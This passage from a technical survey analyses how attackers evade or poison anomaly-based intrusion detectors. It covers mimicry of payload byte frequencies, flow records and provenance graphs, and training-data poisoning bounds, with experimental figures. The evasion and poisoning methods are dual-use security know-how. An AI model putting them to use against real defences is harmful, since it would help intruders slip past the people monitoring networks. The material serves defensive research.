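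Wang and colleagues' 2005 paper assumed that payload contents would be available, and suggested in a footnote how to obtain them from encrypted connections. A detector can run on the receiving computer and read the data after decryption, or a proxy server can decrypt the traffic, let the detector inspect it and encrypt it again. Either arrangement gives PAYL the byte frequencies it needs, but it also makes blending possible again, because the detector compares readable requests with their mean.

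Encryption makes it harder for an attacker to learn what is normal, since someone listening on the network can't read other people's requests. But an attacker can still read the requests of a computer they control. Fogla and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker who knows what service the target runs can generate normal requests and learn from those.

Many network detectors have no access to decrypted traffic, so they must rely on what encryption leaves visible, such as the size, timing and number of connections.

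## Mimicry in flow records and host activity graphs

A flow record describes a connection without its contents. It lists how long the connection lasted, which protocol it used and how many packets and bytes went each way, sometimes with details such as the size of the largest packet. Encryption leaves these totals almost unchanged. The lines in Zeek's connection log are flow records, and many routers produce similar ones in the NetFlow format.

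An attacker disguising a flow has to match normal totals, such as duration and byte count, instead of byte frequencies. The attacker can easily raise these totals by keeping a connection open longer or sending extra bytes, but lowering them is harder without splitting the attack across several connections.

### Moving attack flows toward the normal mean

Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, measured how detection changes as attack flows move toward the mean of normal flows. They replaced each attack vector x with

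x′ = x + ε(μ − x)

where μ is the mean of the normal training flows and ε is the strength of the disguise. At ε = 0 the attack is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it sits on the mean. Suppose an attack flow lasts 10 seconds and contains 1,000 packets, while the normal means are 1 second and 20 packets. At ε = 0.2 the attack becomes a flow of 8.2 seconds and 804 packets. This is the straight line that gives the shortest route into a ball around the mean.

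The flows came from NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, a dataset of 2.39 million flow records based on traffic that an Australian research centre generated for testing detectors. Atif and Ali drew 50,000 normal and 50,000 attack flows, trained on 70% of them and tested on the rest, 15,000 of each kind. The 15,000 test attacks included only about 8,350 distinct flows.

Of each flow's 29 features, 23 changed and six stayed fixed because they are categories, such as the protocol or DNS query type. TCP is protocol 6 and UDP is protocol 17, for example, and a value halfway between them would be meaningless. Atif and Ali also kept packet and byte counts to non-negative whole numbers and did not let any flow retransmit more bytes than it sent.

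They attacked two detectors, XGBoost and RoBERTa. XGBoost combines many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to individual features. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, read each flow as a line of text giving the name and value of every feature. The detection rates in the table were calculated from the F1 values and false-positive rates that Atif and Ali published.

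| ε | XGBoost, F1 | XGBoost, attacks detected | RoBERTa, F1 | RoBERTa, attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.997 | 99.9% | 0.994 | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.972 | 95.1% | 0.970 | 95.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.970 | 94.7% | 0.980 | 96.8% |
| 0.15 | 0.692 | 53.2% | 0.955 | 92.2% |
| 0.20 | 0.619 | 45.1% | 0.968 | 94.5% |
| 0.30 | 0.741 | 59.2% | 0.955 | 92.2% |
| 0.40 | 0.820 | 69.9% | 0.888 | 80.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.772 | 63.2% | 0.945 | 90.3% |
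| 0.70 | 0.655 | 49.0% | 0.925 | 86.7% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0% | 0.996 | 100% |

The false-positive rates stayed at 0.57% for XGBoost and 0.81% for RoBERTa because the normal flows did not change. At these rates, a network with a million normal flows a day would get 5,700 daily false alarms from XGBoost and 8,100 from RoBERTa.

Neither detector is a centroid detector. Both learned from labelled attacks as well as normal flows, and neither measures distance from a mean. The results show the difference, because XGBoost detected fewer attacks at ε = 0.2 than at 0.4, where the disguise was stronger. This cannot happen with a ball centred on μ. With h and m again as the attack's distances from the centre in its fixed and movable features, its distance after the move is

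√(h² + (1 − ε)²m²)

which can only fall as ε grows.

Atif and Ali suggest that XGBoost's results rise and fall because a flow crosses the thresholds of different trees at different points as it moves, and only some of these crossings help the attacker. They did not test this explanation.

At ε = 1, all the attacks have the same values for the 23 movable features, so Atif and Ali treat the result as a single decision repeated 15,000 times and base no claim on it. Still, RoBERTa flagged a flow that matched the normal mean on every movable feature. A centroid detector would give such a flow the lowest possible anomaly score, apart from the contribution of its fixed features. The mean of many different flows need not resemble any one of them, so a detector trained on real flows may flag it as anomalous.

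RoBERTa had an advantage, but XGBoost processed about 5,800 times as many flows per second. RoBERTa also produced more false positives on traffic from a different network, flagging 78% of the normal flows compared with 27% for XGBoost. RoBERTa's figures come from a single training run.

Atif and Ali's results are not a bound on robustness in either direction, although they call them an upper bound. They reason that an attacker may be unable to produce some of the altered flows, but this would make a real attacker evade detection less often, which would imply a lower bound. They also mention that a stronger attacker would aim for a nearby normal flow instead of the overall mean, and such an attacker might evade detection more often.

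An attack can evade detection without moving toward the mean. In *Understanding AI Methods for Intrusion Detection and Cryptographic Leakage*, Zilouchian, Chavez and Koch (2026) took the features that most influenced a classifier and moved any extreme attack values to the edge of the range that covers the middle 90% of normal traffic. In the worst case, the detection rate fell from about 99% to 34%. Changing the ten most influential features weakened detection more than changing twenty. This classifier was also trained on labelled attacks, and the researchers likewise altered the feature values without producing any traffic.

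### A packet-rate limit on bot traffic

In *Characterizing AI-Assisted Bot Traffic in Darknet Data*, Carbajal, Faultersack and colleagues (2026) tested a much simpler detector whose only feature was the number of packets per second. They used real packets from a network telescope, which records traffic sent to about 500,000 unused internet addresses. No real services run at these addresses, so almost all traffic to them comes from automated scans, misconfigured machines or the side effects of attacks elsewhere.

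Carbajal and colleagues used 96 million packets from 2021 as the normal baseline and 96 million from 2025 as bot traffic. They set the limit at the 2021 mean plus three standard deviations, or 57,102 packets per second. The 2025 traffic stayed below this limit 97.47% of the time. A lower limit of 34,928 flagged 90% of the bot traffic but also 68.10% of the baseline.

This is a centroid detector with d = 1. The centroid is the mean packet rate, the radius is three standard deviations, and the accepted region is an interval instead of a ball. The detector raises an alarm only above the upper end. The trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms is the same as with more features, but with one feature it is easier to see why no radius works. The 2021 traffic averaged about 37,700 packets per second, which is above the limit that caught 90% of the bots, so even a radius of zero would have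 been too large to catch that many.

The figures also suggest that no one had to disguise the 2025 traffic. If the per-second rates have the same average as the whole sample, their standard deviation in 2021 was about 6,500. The 2025 traffic averaged 43,900, about one standard deviation above the 2021 average. Two Gaussian distributions with these means and this spread would nearly reproduce the published results. The high limit would miss 98% of the 2025 traffic, while the low limit would catch 92% of it and flag 67% of the baseline. The high limit would have missed any traffic that arrived slightly faster than in 2021 just as easily.

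Carbajal and colleagues attribute the evasion to deliberate pacing because the 2025 traffic had more gaps of 1 to 100 milliseconds between consecutive packets. But they inferred the motive from the timing alone. A scanning program may send slowly because its connection is slow, it waits for replies or its author set a modest speed. At 43,900 packets per second, the average gap is also only about 0.02 milliseconds, so if they pooled packets from all senders, a gap of 1 millisecond is a lull in the whole stream and is weak evidence of how any one bot paces itself.

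The 2021 traffic labelled "normal" was itself mostly unsolicited scanning, so the 68.10% is not a false-positive rate for harmless activity on a working network. The experiment shows that packet rate barely distinguishes one year's background noise from another's. It does not measure how well an attacker can imitate a company's ordinary traffic.

### Graphs of activity on a computer

A detector on a single computer can record much more than a flow record contains. A provenance graph shows how the processes, files and network connections on a computer have affected one another. Each of these is a node, and each event, such as a process reading a file or starting another process, is an arrow, or edge, between two nodes. Following the edges backwards from a suspicious file can lead to the program that wrote it and the connection that program had open.

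In one recorded attack, the Firefox browser connected to a malicious advertising server, which exploited a flaw to run a program in Firefox's memory. That program started a new process that had full control of the machine and connected to the attacker's server. Firefox often opens connections and starts processes, so many of these events look ordinary on their own. But Firefox rarely writes a new program to disk and runs it, and this gives the graph a shape that normal browsing doesn't produce.

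StreamSpot and Unicorn are centroid detectors for such graphs. *Fast Memory-efficient Anomaly Detection in Streaming Heterogeneous Graphs* (2016) introduced StreamSpot, which clusters normal graphs, keeps a centroid for each cluster and ranks new graphs by how anomalous they are. StreamSpot updates a graph's summary with every new event and can process more than 100,000 edges per second.

*Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*, a 2023 study by Goyal, Han and colleagues of mimicry against provenance detectors, gives the most detailed account of StreamSpot's distance limit. StreamSpot first cuts the surroundings of each node into small chunks. It keeps only the type of each entity, so a password file and a program on disk both become "file". It then converts each chunk into a list of 1s and −1s, adds up the lists for the whole graph and keeps only the sign of each total as the graph's feature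 vector. For each cluster, StreamSpot computes the centroid and a standard deviation σ, and it accepts a new graph if its distance from some centroid is at most 3σ.

As the graph grows, Unicorn counts at regular intervals how often each kind of chunk has occurred and compresses the counts into a vector, so each training graph yields a series of vectors. Unicorn clusters each series, sets limits from the centroids and standard deviations in the same way, and records the order in which the graph passed from one cluster to the next. It raises an alarm if a new graph fits no cluster or passes through the clusters in an order not recorded in training.

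Neither limit comes from an explicit false-positive target, and the available data are barely enough to measure the false-positive rate either one achieves. StreamSpot's dataset, which *UNICORN* (2020) also used to compare the two detectors, contains five harmless scenarios with 100 graphs each. With 500 normal graphs in total, a single false alarm already gives a rate of 0.2%. *UNICORN* could not extend the comparison to larger datasets because StreamSpot could not handle the size of the graphs or the number of edge types.

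### Adding normal structure to an attack

Goyal and colleagues kept every step of an attack and added structure that resembled normal activity on the same computer. This dilutes the attack's share of the feature vector, much as padding a packet does against PAYL. StreamSpot keeps only the sign of each position's total, so the normal chunks only have to outweigh the attack's. If the attack's chunks add up to −20 in one position and the normal ones to 30, the total is 10, and StreamSpot records the same sign as for a normal graph.

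An attacker can add any number of harmless actions to a host activity graph through the processes they control, whereas a packet has room for only a limited amount of padding. However, Goyal and colleagues acknowledge about their simplified illustration that adding only a little normal structure would not have been enough to evade detection.

Goyal and colleagues tested five detectors, including StreamSpot and Unicorn, on more than 100 attack graphs from StreamSpot's dataset and DARPA exercises. The detectors could reliably recognise the original attacks, but every modified attack evaded every detector. They also adapted the method to live attack demonstrations, and found that running several detectors together did not prevent evasion.

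All 100 attack graphs in StreamSpot's dataset are runs of a single scenario, so much of the evidence probably concerns one attack. The choice of additions mattered, since a general-purpose program that used reinforcement learning to search for disguises ran against StreamSpot for seven days without finding any that worked.

The centroid is only part of the explanation, because the other three detectors work differently. ProvDetector, for example, selects the rarest paths through a graph and compares them with similar paths from training. According to Goyal and colleagues, all five detectors discard much of a graph's history to get a compact model. The attack's events are still in the log, but the summary of the graph no longer stands out.

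### Detectors that judge single entities

One response is to score each process, file and connection separately instead of summarising the whole graph. Normal activity elsewhere on the computer then cannot dilute the score of a malicious process. Two papers from 2026 describe such detectors and report that the 2023 attack fails against them.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced ProvFusion in *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges*. It gives each entity three separate scores for its attributes (such as file path), its place in the graph and the plausibility of its interactions. Seven rules combine these scores in different ways, and ProvFusion flags an entity if at least four rules exceed their thresholds. Each rule's threshold is the highest value it reached on normal validation data. ProvFusion measures distances to the nearest normal examples, not to a mean.

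Yang and colleagues reran the earlier attack using Goyal and colleagues' released code. The published figures fit CADETS E3, a DARPA dataset with 68 malicious entities. The row without added edges comes from their main test on that dataset.

| Edges added | Malicious entities flagged | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 23 | 31 |
| 5,000 | 22 | 34 |

By Yang and colleagues' figures, ProvFusion lost two of the 24 malicious entities it had found before, although they write that it still identified all of them. The loss is small compared with the complete evasion in 2023. False positives rose because the additions looked out of place. Some of these alarms might help the defender, since they would point to activity that the attacker had caused. Even without a disguise, ProvFusion missed 44 of the 68 malicious entities. It still detected all three attacks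 in that dataset, because Yang and colleagues count an attack as detected if ProvFusion flags any entity involved in it.

The other detector, *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026), uses many small balls. A neural network turns each entity's behaviour into a vector, and ProvAgent groups the vectors by identity, which is the name of a process or the port of a connection. Each identity has a centroid, the mean of its normal vectors, and a radius set by the quantile rule as the smallest that encloses a chosen share of those vectors. ProvAgent flags an entity that lies outside the ball for its own identity or is closer to the centroid of another. A web server that behaves like a file-search program therefore raises an alarm, even if searching for files is common on that computer.

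Yan and colleagues also applied the released code to CADETS E3 and report that ProvAgent's detection performance stayed stable. A centroid detector can evidently withstand this attack if the balls around its centroids are small and specific enough. The added structure was normal for the computer but often abnormal for the entity that performed it, so it could push the vector away from the right centroid.

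ProvAgent still raised many false alarms despite using many small balls. On the unmodified dataset, it flagged 19 malicious entities and 1,941 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred was real. The false-positive rate was 0.7%. ProvAgent passes its alarms to a group of language-model agents, which investigate them and discard those they classify as harmless.

Yan and colleagues found that tolerating fewer normal entities outside the balls led to more false positives, and that tolerating too many could cause ProvAgent to miss subtle attacks. This is puzzling because their formula implies the reverse. A lower tolerance requires a larger radius, which should flag fewer harmless entities and miss more attacks.

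### An attack aimed at single entities

Neither robustness test used an attack designed for the detector it tested. The 2023 attack was built to change the summary of a whole graph, and Yang and colleagues write that it is not directly suitable for evaluating detectors like theirs. They leave designing an attack that can deceive such detectors to future work. Yan and colleagues reused the existing code.

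In *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies*, Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban did design an attack for detectors that judge single entities. It too adds normal-looking structure, but chooses it separately for each malicious entity, to move that entity's vector toward those of harmless entities of the same type. In tests on four detectors (Flash, Magic, NodLink and Threatrace), the share of malicious entities detected fell by 59% on average, and to zero in the worst case, while the false-positive rate hardly changed. The attack reduced detection by over 35% more than earlier methods did and needed about a seventh as many added edges.

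Yang and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark as evidence that judging single entities protects against mimicry. The benchmark included all four detectors, and the 2023 attack left such detectors largely unaffected. They resisted it because it had a different target, and this resistance did not carry over to an attack aimed at them.

Nasr and colleagues did not test ProvFusion or ProvAgent, which might do better. An attack on ProvFusion would have to get past enough of its rules to prevent a majority vote, and one on ProvAgent would have to imitate a particular program instead of processes in general. But ProvAgent still relies on a ball around a centroid, so a malicious entity can evade it by moving toward the centroid of its own identity until it is inside the radius and no other centroid is closer. The neural network makes it hard to tell which real actions would have that effect.

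The attacker also needs to know a lot. Nasr and colleagues mainly assume that the attacker knows or can infer how the detector works and can test whether a disguise succeeds, for instance on a copy of the detector trained on similar data. They also consider an attacker who doesn't know which detector is running and can't test the disguise in advance.

### Comparing the kinds of test

| Test | What changed | Is the activity possible? | Was the disguise designed for the detector? |
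|---|---|---|---|
| Atif and Ali | Flow features, moved toward the normal mean | Not established | No |
| Carbajal and colleagues | Nothing, since the packets are real recordings | Yes | Unknown |
| Goyal and colleagues | Attack graphs, with normal structure added | Shown in live demonstrations | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues, Yan and colleagues | The same kind of graphs, from the 2023 code | As in the 2023 study | No |

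Interpolation in feature space gives researchers the most control over the strength of the disguise. They can set it to any level and find where detection fails, which makes interpolation a good way to measure the margin around a detector. But the result describes the detector's boundary, and real traffic may be unable to produce the feature values that evade detection.

Recorded traffic avoids this doubt because every packet was really sent. But a recording includes no undisguised version of the same attack for comparison. With recordings of the same bots sending at full speed, Carbajal and colleagues could have measured how much the slower pace contributed to the evasion.

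Replayed attacks are the most relevant test for an operator because the harmful steps remain in the graph. One successful disguise proves that a detector can be evaded, but a failed one rules out only that disguise. The 2023 results are therefore stronger evidence against StreamSpot and Unicorn than the 2026 replays are in favour of ProvFusion and ProvAgent.

Unlike Fogla and colleagues' work on PAYL, none of these experiments measured how a centroid detector's false-positive target affects the difficulty of evasion. ProvAgent would suit such a test well because the share of normal entities it may exclude directly determines its radius. Yan and colleagues tried four values of that share, from 0 to 8%, but only on undisguised attacks.

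## What happens when the detector keeps retraining

If a detector recomputes its mean as new traffic arrives, an attacker can also evade it by moving the ball instead of disguising the attack.

Detectors retrain because normal activity changes, sometimes drastically. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites a comparison of two datasets from the same industrial test plant at different times. The data had changed so much that a detector trained on the older dataset was useless.

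Usually nobody checks the new traffic by hand before the detector learns from it. An attacker who cannot change the stored data can still add to it by sending traffic. Kloft and Laskov describe such an attacker as having "append" but not "write" permission.

### How far one input can move the centroid

In Kloft and Laskov's model, the detector starts with a centroid c computed from clean data and a fixed radius r. It discards any new event that raises an alarm and learns from the rest. The simplest update treats the centroid as the average of n events, called the window, and replaces one n-th of that average with the new event x:

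c_new = c + (x − c)/n

An accepted event lies at most r from c, so it can move the centroid by at most r/n. An attacker achieves this maximum with an event on the edge of the ball, in the direction of the planned attack. The ball moves with its centre, so the next input can lie slightly farther out. The attack at a gets in once the centroid has covered the distance ||a − c|| − r, which takes

(||a − c|| − r) / (r/n) = nδ

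inputs, where δ is the attack's relative distance. Discarding the events that raise alarms is essential, because otherwise a single extreme event could move the mean any distance.

In this formula, a larger radius both shortens the distance to cover and lengthens each step. In the earlier Gaussian example with two features and an attack at a distance of 5, lowering the false-positive target from 0.1 to 0.001 reduced the smallest change a mimicry attack needs by a factor of 2.2. With n = 1,000, lowering the target this way also cuts the number of poisoning inputs from about 1,330 to about 340, a factor of 3.9.

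### Long and short memories

Nelson and Joseph published the first analysis of this attack in 2006, according to *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019). The problem arose from work on an email virus detector. Nelson admits in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010) that he and his colleagues had designed the detector without considering that someone might contaminate the training data.

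Their analysis assumes a very strong attacker, who knows the detector's exact state and supplies all the new data. But the detector never discards an event it has learned from. The k-th attack input is therefore only one of n + k events and moves the centroid by at most r/(n + k). After i inputs, the displacement in radii is at most

Dᵢ = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The logarithm appears because the sum is smaller than the area under the curve 1/t between n and n + i. Solving for i shows that an attack δ radii outside the ball needs at least n(e^δ − 1) inputs, a minimum that grows exponentially with distance.

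With a fixed window, the steps do not shrink. Kloft and Laskov show that the displacement is then simply

Dᵢ = i/n

The table compares the two for n = 1,000. Its first two rows show the closest and farthest of the 20 web exploit classes measured.

| Relative distance δ | Inputs needed, unlimited memory | Inputs needed, fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.058 | 60 | 58 |
| 0.179 | 196 | 179 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
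| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Unlimited memory defends strongly against distant attacks but hardly affects attacks that start close to the ball. At 0.179 radii, the attacker needs only about 10% more inputs.

Retraining less often also hinders distant attacks much more than near ones. If the detector retrains only T times, instead of after every event, Nelson's bound becomes n(1 − δ/T)^(−T) − n, for T greater than δ. All the inputs in a batch have to fit inside the same ball, so the attacker cannot place each one farther out than the last as the ball moves. For an attack 2 radii outside, limiting the detector to ten retrainings raises the number of inputs the attacker needs from 6,389 to 8,313, and limiting it to four raises the number to 15,000. For an attack 0.179 radii outside, even limiting it to one retraining raises the number only from 196 to 218.

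A long memory also makes the detector slow to follow legitimate changes in traffic. Suppose normal traffic settles around a new mean and the detector accepts all of it. With unlimited memory, the centroid needs 9n new events to cover 90% of the distance, so a detector trained on one year of traffic would take another nine years. With a fixed window, it needs about 2.3n. Nelson acknowledges this drawback. Kloft and Laskov argue that keeping all past data defeats the purpose of updating, and suggest a large but fixed window as a compromise, since doubling n doubles the number of inputs the attacker needs.

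### Choosing which event to discard

Replacing part of the average is convenient because the detector stores only the centroid. A detector that stores all n events can instead discard a random event, the oldest event or the one most similar to the new event.

Discarding a random event gives the same displacement on average. Discarding the oldest event is slightly worse for the defender at first, because the window loses normal events from around the original centroid while all the attacker's inputs stay. With n = 1,000, the attacker then needs about 165 inputs for the farthest exploit instead of 179.

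Discarding the most similar event preserves variety in the window, but the centroid still moved steadily toward the attack when Kloft and Laskov tested this rule. They used artificial Gaussian data with a window of 100 events and between 2 and 100 features. With few features, the centroid moved about as far as it did with unlimited memory, but with many features it moved faster than under the simple averaging rule.

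They then tried the rule on real web requests, with a window of 250 and one exploit from each of the 20 classes. All the attacks succeeded after overwriting 2% to 35% of the window, or roughly 5 to 88 requests. The centroid moved about half as fast as the averaging formula predicts, partly because each poisoning input needed a feature vector of length 1, like every other request in their experiments.

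### An attacker who supplies only part of the traffic

So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. On a working network, normal events keep arriving too, and they pull the centroid back.

Let ν be the attacker's share of the training stream, and measure all distances in radii. Each attack input moves the centroid forward by 1/n. Each normal event moves it back by D/n on average, where D is the current displacement, because normal events still centre on the starting point. The expected change per event is therefore

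(ν − (1 − ν)D) / n

The forward push stays the same throughout, while the backward pull grows with the displacement. They balance when

D = ν/(1 − ν)

and the average displacement never exceeds this ceiling, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the stream can move the centroid by at most 0.053 radii, and one with half the stream by one radius. Kloft and Laskov checked the result with 500,000 simulated events, a window of 100,000 and ν = 5%, and the displacement closely followed the theoretical curve.

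Setting the ceiling equal to δ gives the smallest share that can succeed:

ν = δ/(1 + δ) = 1 − r/||a − c||

A mimicry attack has to cover the same fraction of the distance to the centroid, so a wider radius helps both kinds of attacker equally by this measure. For the attack at a distance of 5 in the Gaussian example, lowering the false-positive target from 0.1 to 0.001 cuts the required share from 57% to 26%.

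An attacker whose share of the events is just above the required minimum makes slow progress. With n = 1,000 and ν = 16%, the average displacement reaches 0.179 radii after about 3,340 events, of which about 535 are the attacker's. An attacker in full control needs 179 events to reach the same displacement.

An attacker with slightly less than that share of the traffic may still succeed by chance, because the ceiling applies only to the average displacement. At ν = 14% the ceiling is 0.163 radii, only 0.016 short of the farthest exploit. With a window of n = 1,000 points, Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance allows a long-run standard deviation of up to 0.026 radii, so random variation could carry the centroid far enough. With n = 100,000 the standard deviation is at most 0.0026 radii, which is another reason to prefer a large window.

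### The shares that web exploits would need

Kloft and Laskov applied the formula to the relative distances they had measured for the 20 classes of exploit and calculated required shares ranging from 5.5% to 15.2%. They did not measure these shares in 20 separate attacks.

They considered such shares a significant obstacle on highly visible sites, where generating enough traffic could be exorbitantly expensive. The amount needed depends on how busy the site is, because the attacker has to send δ inputs for every normal event. For the farthest exploit, that is 179 for every 1,000 normal requests. On a site with a million normal requests a day, the attacker would have to send about two a second, which a single computer could easily do. It may be harder in practice to hide that one visitor accounts for 15% of the traffic.

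### Why false alarms help the defender

The ceiling of ν/(1 − ν) assumes that the detector accepts every normal event throughout the attack. But as the ball moves, some normal events on the side away from the attack fall outside it. They raise alarms and the detector does not learn from them, so they no longer pull the centroid back. The displacement could accelerate as a result.

Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the ball rejects more than a share α of normal events, the detector abandons the current centroid and reloads a safe one. Here α is a limit on the false-positive rate during updating, and the operator has to set it somewhat above the usual target. As long as the rate stays within the limit, at least 1 − α of the normal events still pull the centroid back. The accepted events may lean toward the attack, since the missing ones come mostly from the other side, but this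 adds at most α radii per normal event. The forces balance no later than when

(1 − ν)(1 − α)D = ν + α(1 − ν)

which gives the ceiling

D = (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

| Attacker's share ν | Ceiling, α = 0 | Ceiling, α = 0.005 | Ceiling, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.108 |
| 14% | 0.163 | 0.169 | 0.224 |
| 16% | 0.190 | 0.196 | 0.253 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 1.010 | 1.105 |

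A limit of 0.5% barely raises the ceiling, whereas a limit of 5% doubles it for an attacker with 5% of the traffic. The guarantee no longer holds for the farthest exploit once the limit exceeds about 15%.

To choose a practical limit on the false-positive rate, Kloft and Laskov simulated poisoning attacks that made up different shares of the traffic and measured the rate on 500 normal requests not used to update the detector. They concluded that a limit of 0.5% would not disrupt normal operation. But 0.5% of 500 is 2.5 requests, so three false alarms would have exceeded the limit.

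They then simulated attacks with two exploits against the averaging detector. For the farthest exploit, the formula predicts a required share of 15.2%, and the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. For the closest, it predicts 5.5%, and the attack failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. These predictions ignore the 0.5% false-positive limit. Including it lowers them to 14.8% and 5.0%, which also fit the results. The predictions match the results well, but the normal requests came from the same pool throughout, so the simulation did not include the changes in traffic that make retraining necessary.

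Poisoning differs most from mimicry in its effect on the false-positive rate. Mimicry leaves the ball in place, so the rate doesn't change and can't reveal the attack. Poisoning moves the ball away from normal traffic, so more normal events raise alarms. In the Gaussian example with two features and a starting rate of 0.1%, the rate rises as follows:

| Displacement (radii) | Normal events rejected |
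|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.179 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% |
| 1 | more than half |

Almost any operator would notice the rise in false alarms if the centroid had moved by half a radius. But a displacement of 0.179 radii, which was enough for every exploit in the experiments, would not raise false alarms to the 0.5% limit in this example. The rise is therefore a good warning only of attacks that start far out.

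The safeguard can also stop updates when the detector needs them. After the PDF uploads at Columbia, the false-positive rate of 1.3% would have exceeded a 0.5% limit, and the detector would have stopped learning about the new files. An attacker could try to stop updates in the same way with harmless but unusual traffic, because the operator sees only alarms and has to work out which ones are false. Kloft and Laskov acknowledge that too low a limit would suspend updating almost permanently. They suggest holding new training data back from the detector, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-positive rate.

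Attackers who poison more complex detectors must also avoid causing false alarms. Kravchik and colleagues studied autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal sensor readings and raise an alarm when they reproduce new ones badly. The attacker had to falsify readings gradually, without triggering alarms or making normal readings trigger them. They report successful poisoning on both synthetic and real industrial data. An earlier version of the work, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), found that the detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in data from a water-treatment test plant. The detector could accept poisoned data only for a small set of attack types and sizes. It is therefore less clear how easily an attacker can poison these detectors than a centroid.

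### When the assumptions fail

Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the training data and the centroid at every step, and can place an input anywhere in feature space. Both assumptions overstate what a real attacker can do, which makes the bounds more conservative, but other assumptions favour the defender.

The first is clean initial training data. Suppose the original training data contains one copy of the farthest exploit for every ten normal events. These copies move the mean by 1.179/11 ≈ 0.107 radii before the detector is in use. If the radius stays the same, the attack is only 0.072 radii outside the ball, and an attacker in full control of a 1,000-event window needs 72 inputs instead of 179. Normal traffic will gradually move the mean back, but this helps only if it happens before the attack.

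Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured how contaminated initial training data affected 11 detectors, again using data from a water-treatment test plant. They added attack records to the normal training data, in amounts from 1% to 10% of its size. Detectors that compare an event with its nearest neighbours or with the local density of the data deteriorated most, while several others, including one based on principal components, stayed relatively stable. Performance on clean data did not predict how well a detector tolerated contamination. None of the 11 was a plain centroid detector. Ozbek and colleagues also set the alarm thresholds with uncontaminated, labelled data, so an operator whose calibration data contained the same attacks would probably get worse results.

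The bounds also assume that the mean of normal traffic stays fixed, but detectors are retrained because normal traffic changes. If legitimate changes move the mean 0.05 radii toward the planned attack, the upper bound rises by the same amount. An attacker who controls 14% of the stream could then reach 0.213 radii instead of 0.163, which is more than the farthest exploit requires.

The version with a false-positive limit also assumes that normal data are symmetric along the direction of the attack. Without symmetry, reloading the safe centroid could itself help the attacker on average. Kloft and Laskov note that a Gaussian kernel can break this assumption, but say their bounds remained accurate in practice. Their attack simulations did not test this case, because they used the ordinary 3-gram features without such a kernel.

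Finally, the radius has to stay fixed. Kloft and Laskov argue that operators usually set it by hand after inspecting alarms, and that learning it automatically would expose it to poisoning too. Suppose a detector instead regularly resets the radius r with the quantile rule. After the centroid has moved by 0.1 radii, some stored normal events on the far side may be up to 1.1 radii away, and the rule enlarges the ball to include them. The attacker's next step can then be longer. The larger ball also returns the false-positive rate to its target, which removes the rise in alarms that should have halted the updates.

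## Tighter detectors and what they cost

The most direct defence against mimicry is a smaller radius. If an attacker can move the feature vector a of an attack by a distance of at most b, the altered attack stays outside the ball as long as

r < ||a − c|| − b

A smaller radius causes more false alarms. In the Gaussian case with two features, a false-positive rate of 0.1% requires a radius of 3.72, so an attacker has to move an attack at a distance of 5 by 1.28 to bring it within the radius. To stop an attacker who can move it by almost 2.28, the operator has to reduce the radius to 2.72, which raises the false-positive rate to about 2.5%. With a million normal events a day, that means about 25,000 false alarms instead of 1,000.

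### How fast false alarms grow

The table shows how the false-positive rate changes when an operator shrinks a radius that was set for a rate of 0.1%. It uses the same three distributions as the earlier comparison of targets.

| Reduction in radius | Gaussian, d = 2 | Gaussian, d = 100 | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.12% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 4% | 0.14% |
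| 2 | 23% | 36% | 0.2% |

Tightening the detector seems to add few false positives in the heavy-tailed case only because the radius starts at 9.96, so the ball already contains the attack at a distance of 5. Reducing the radius to 2.72 would raise the false-positive rate to 4.9%.

With many features, there may be no workable radius. The farthest class of web exploits in Kloft and Laskov's measurements lay 0.179 radii outside the ball. If an attacker can move such an exploit by half a radius, the operator has to shrink the ball by about a third to catch it. In the Gaussian case with two features, shrinking it that much raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 4%. With 100 features, the new radius is 8.3, but a typical normal event is about 10 from the centroid, so the detector would flag 99% of normal events.

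Perdisci and colleagues trained PAYL on one day of requests to their department's web server and tested it on the next four days, together with 18 attacks. At a false-positive rate of 0.15%, or about 500 packets a day, PAYL detected 17 of the attacks. It detected the other, a polymorphic blending attack, only when they tightened the threshold until PAYL flagged 4.02% of normal packets, or about 13,000 a day. The attack's designers had shaped it to match pairs of bytes, not the single bytes that PAYL counted. In the original blending experiments, attacks shaped for single bytes got past PAYL even at a false-positive rate of 10%.

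### Choosing the threshold as a game

An operator who knows which features an attacker can change may be able to choose a better threshold, not just a smaller one. Anindya and Kantarcioglu treat this choice as a game in which the defender moves first and the attacker then makes the best available response.

Their detector has k centroids and flags an event that is farther than a threshold t from all of them, so t is the radius of every ball. The ordinary way to choose k and t is to minimise

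w × (false positives) + (1 − w) × (missed attacks)

on a set of labelled events, where w sets the relative importance of the two errors. The hardened version changes what counts as a missed attack. It includes every attack that the detector accepts, and also every attack that the attacker could alter so that the detector accepts it.

To find out whether such an alteration exists, the defender solves the attacker's problem. Given an attack x, the attacker looks for the altered vector x′ that minimises

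Σ (x′ⱼ − xⱼ)²

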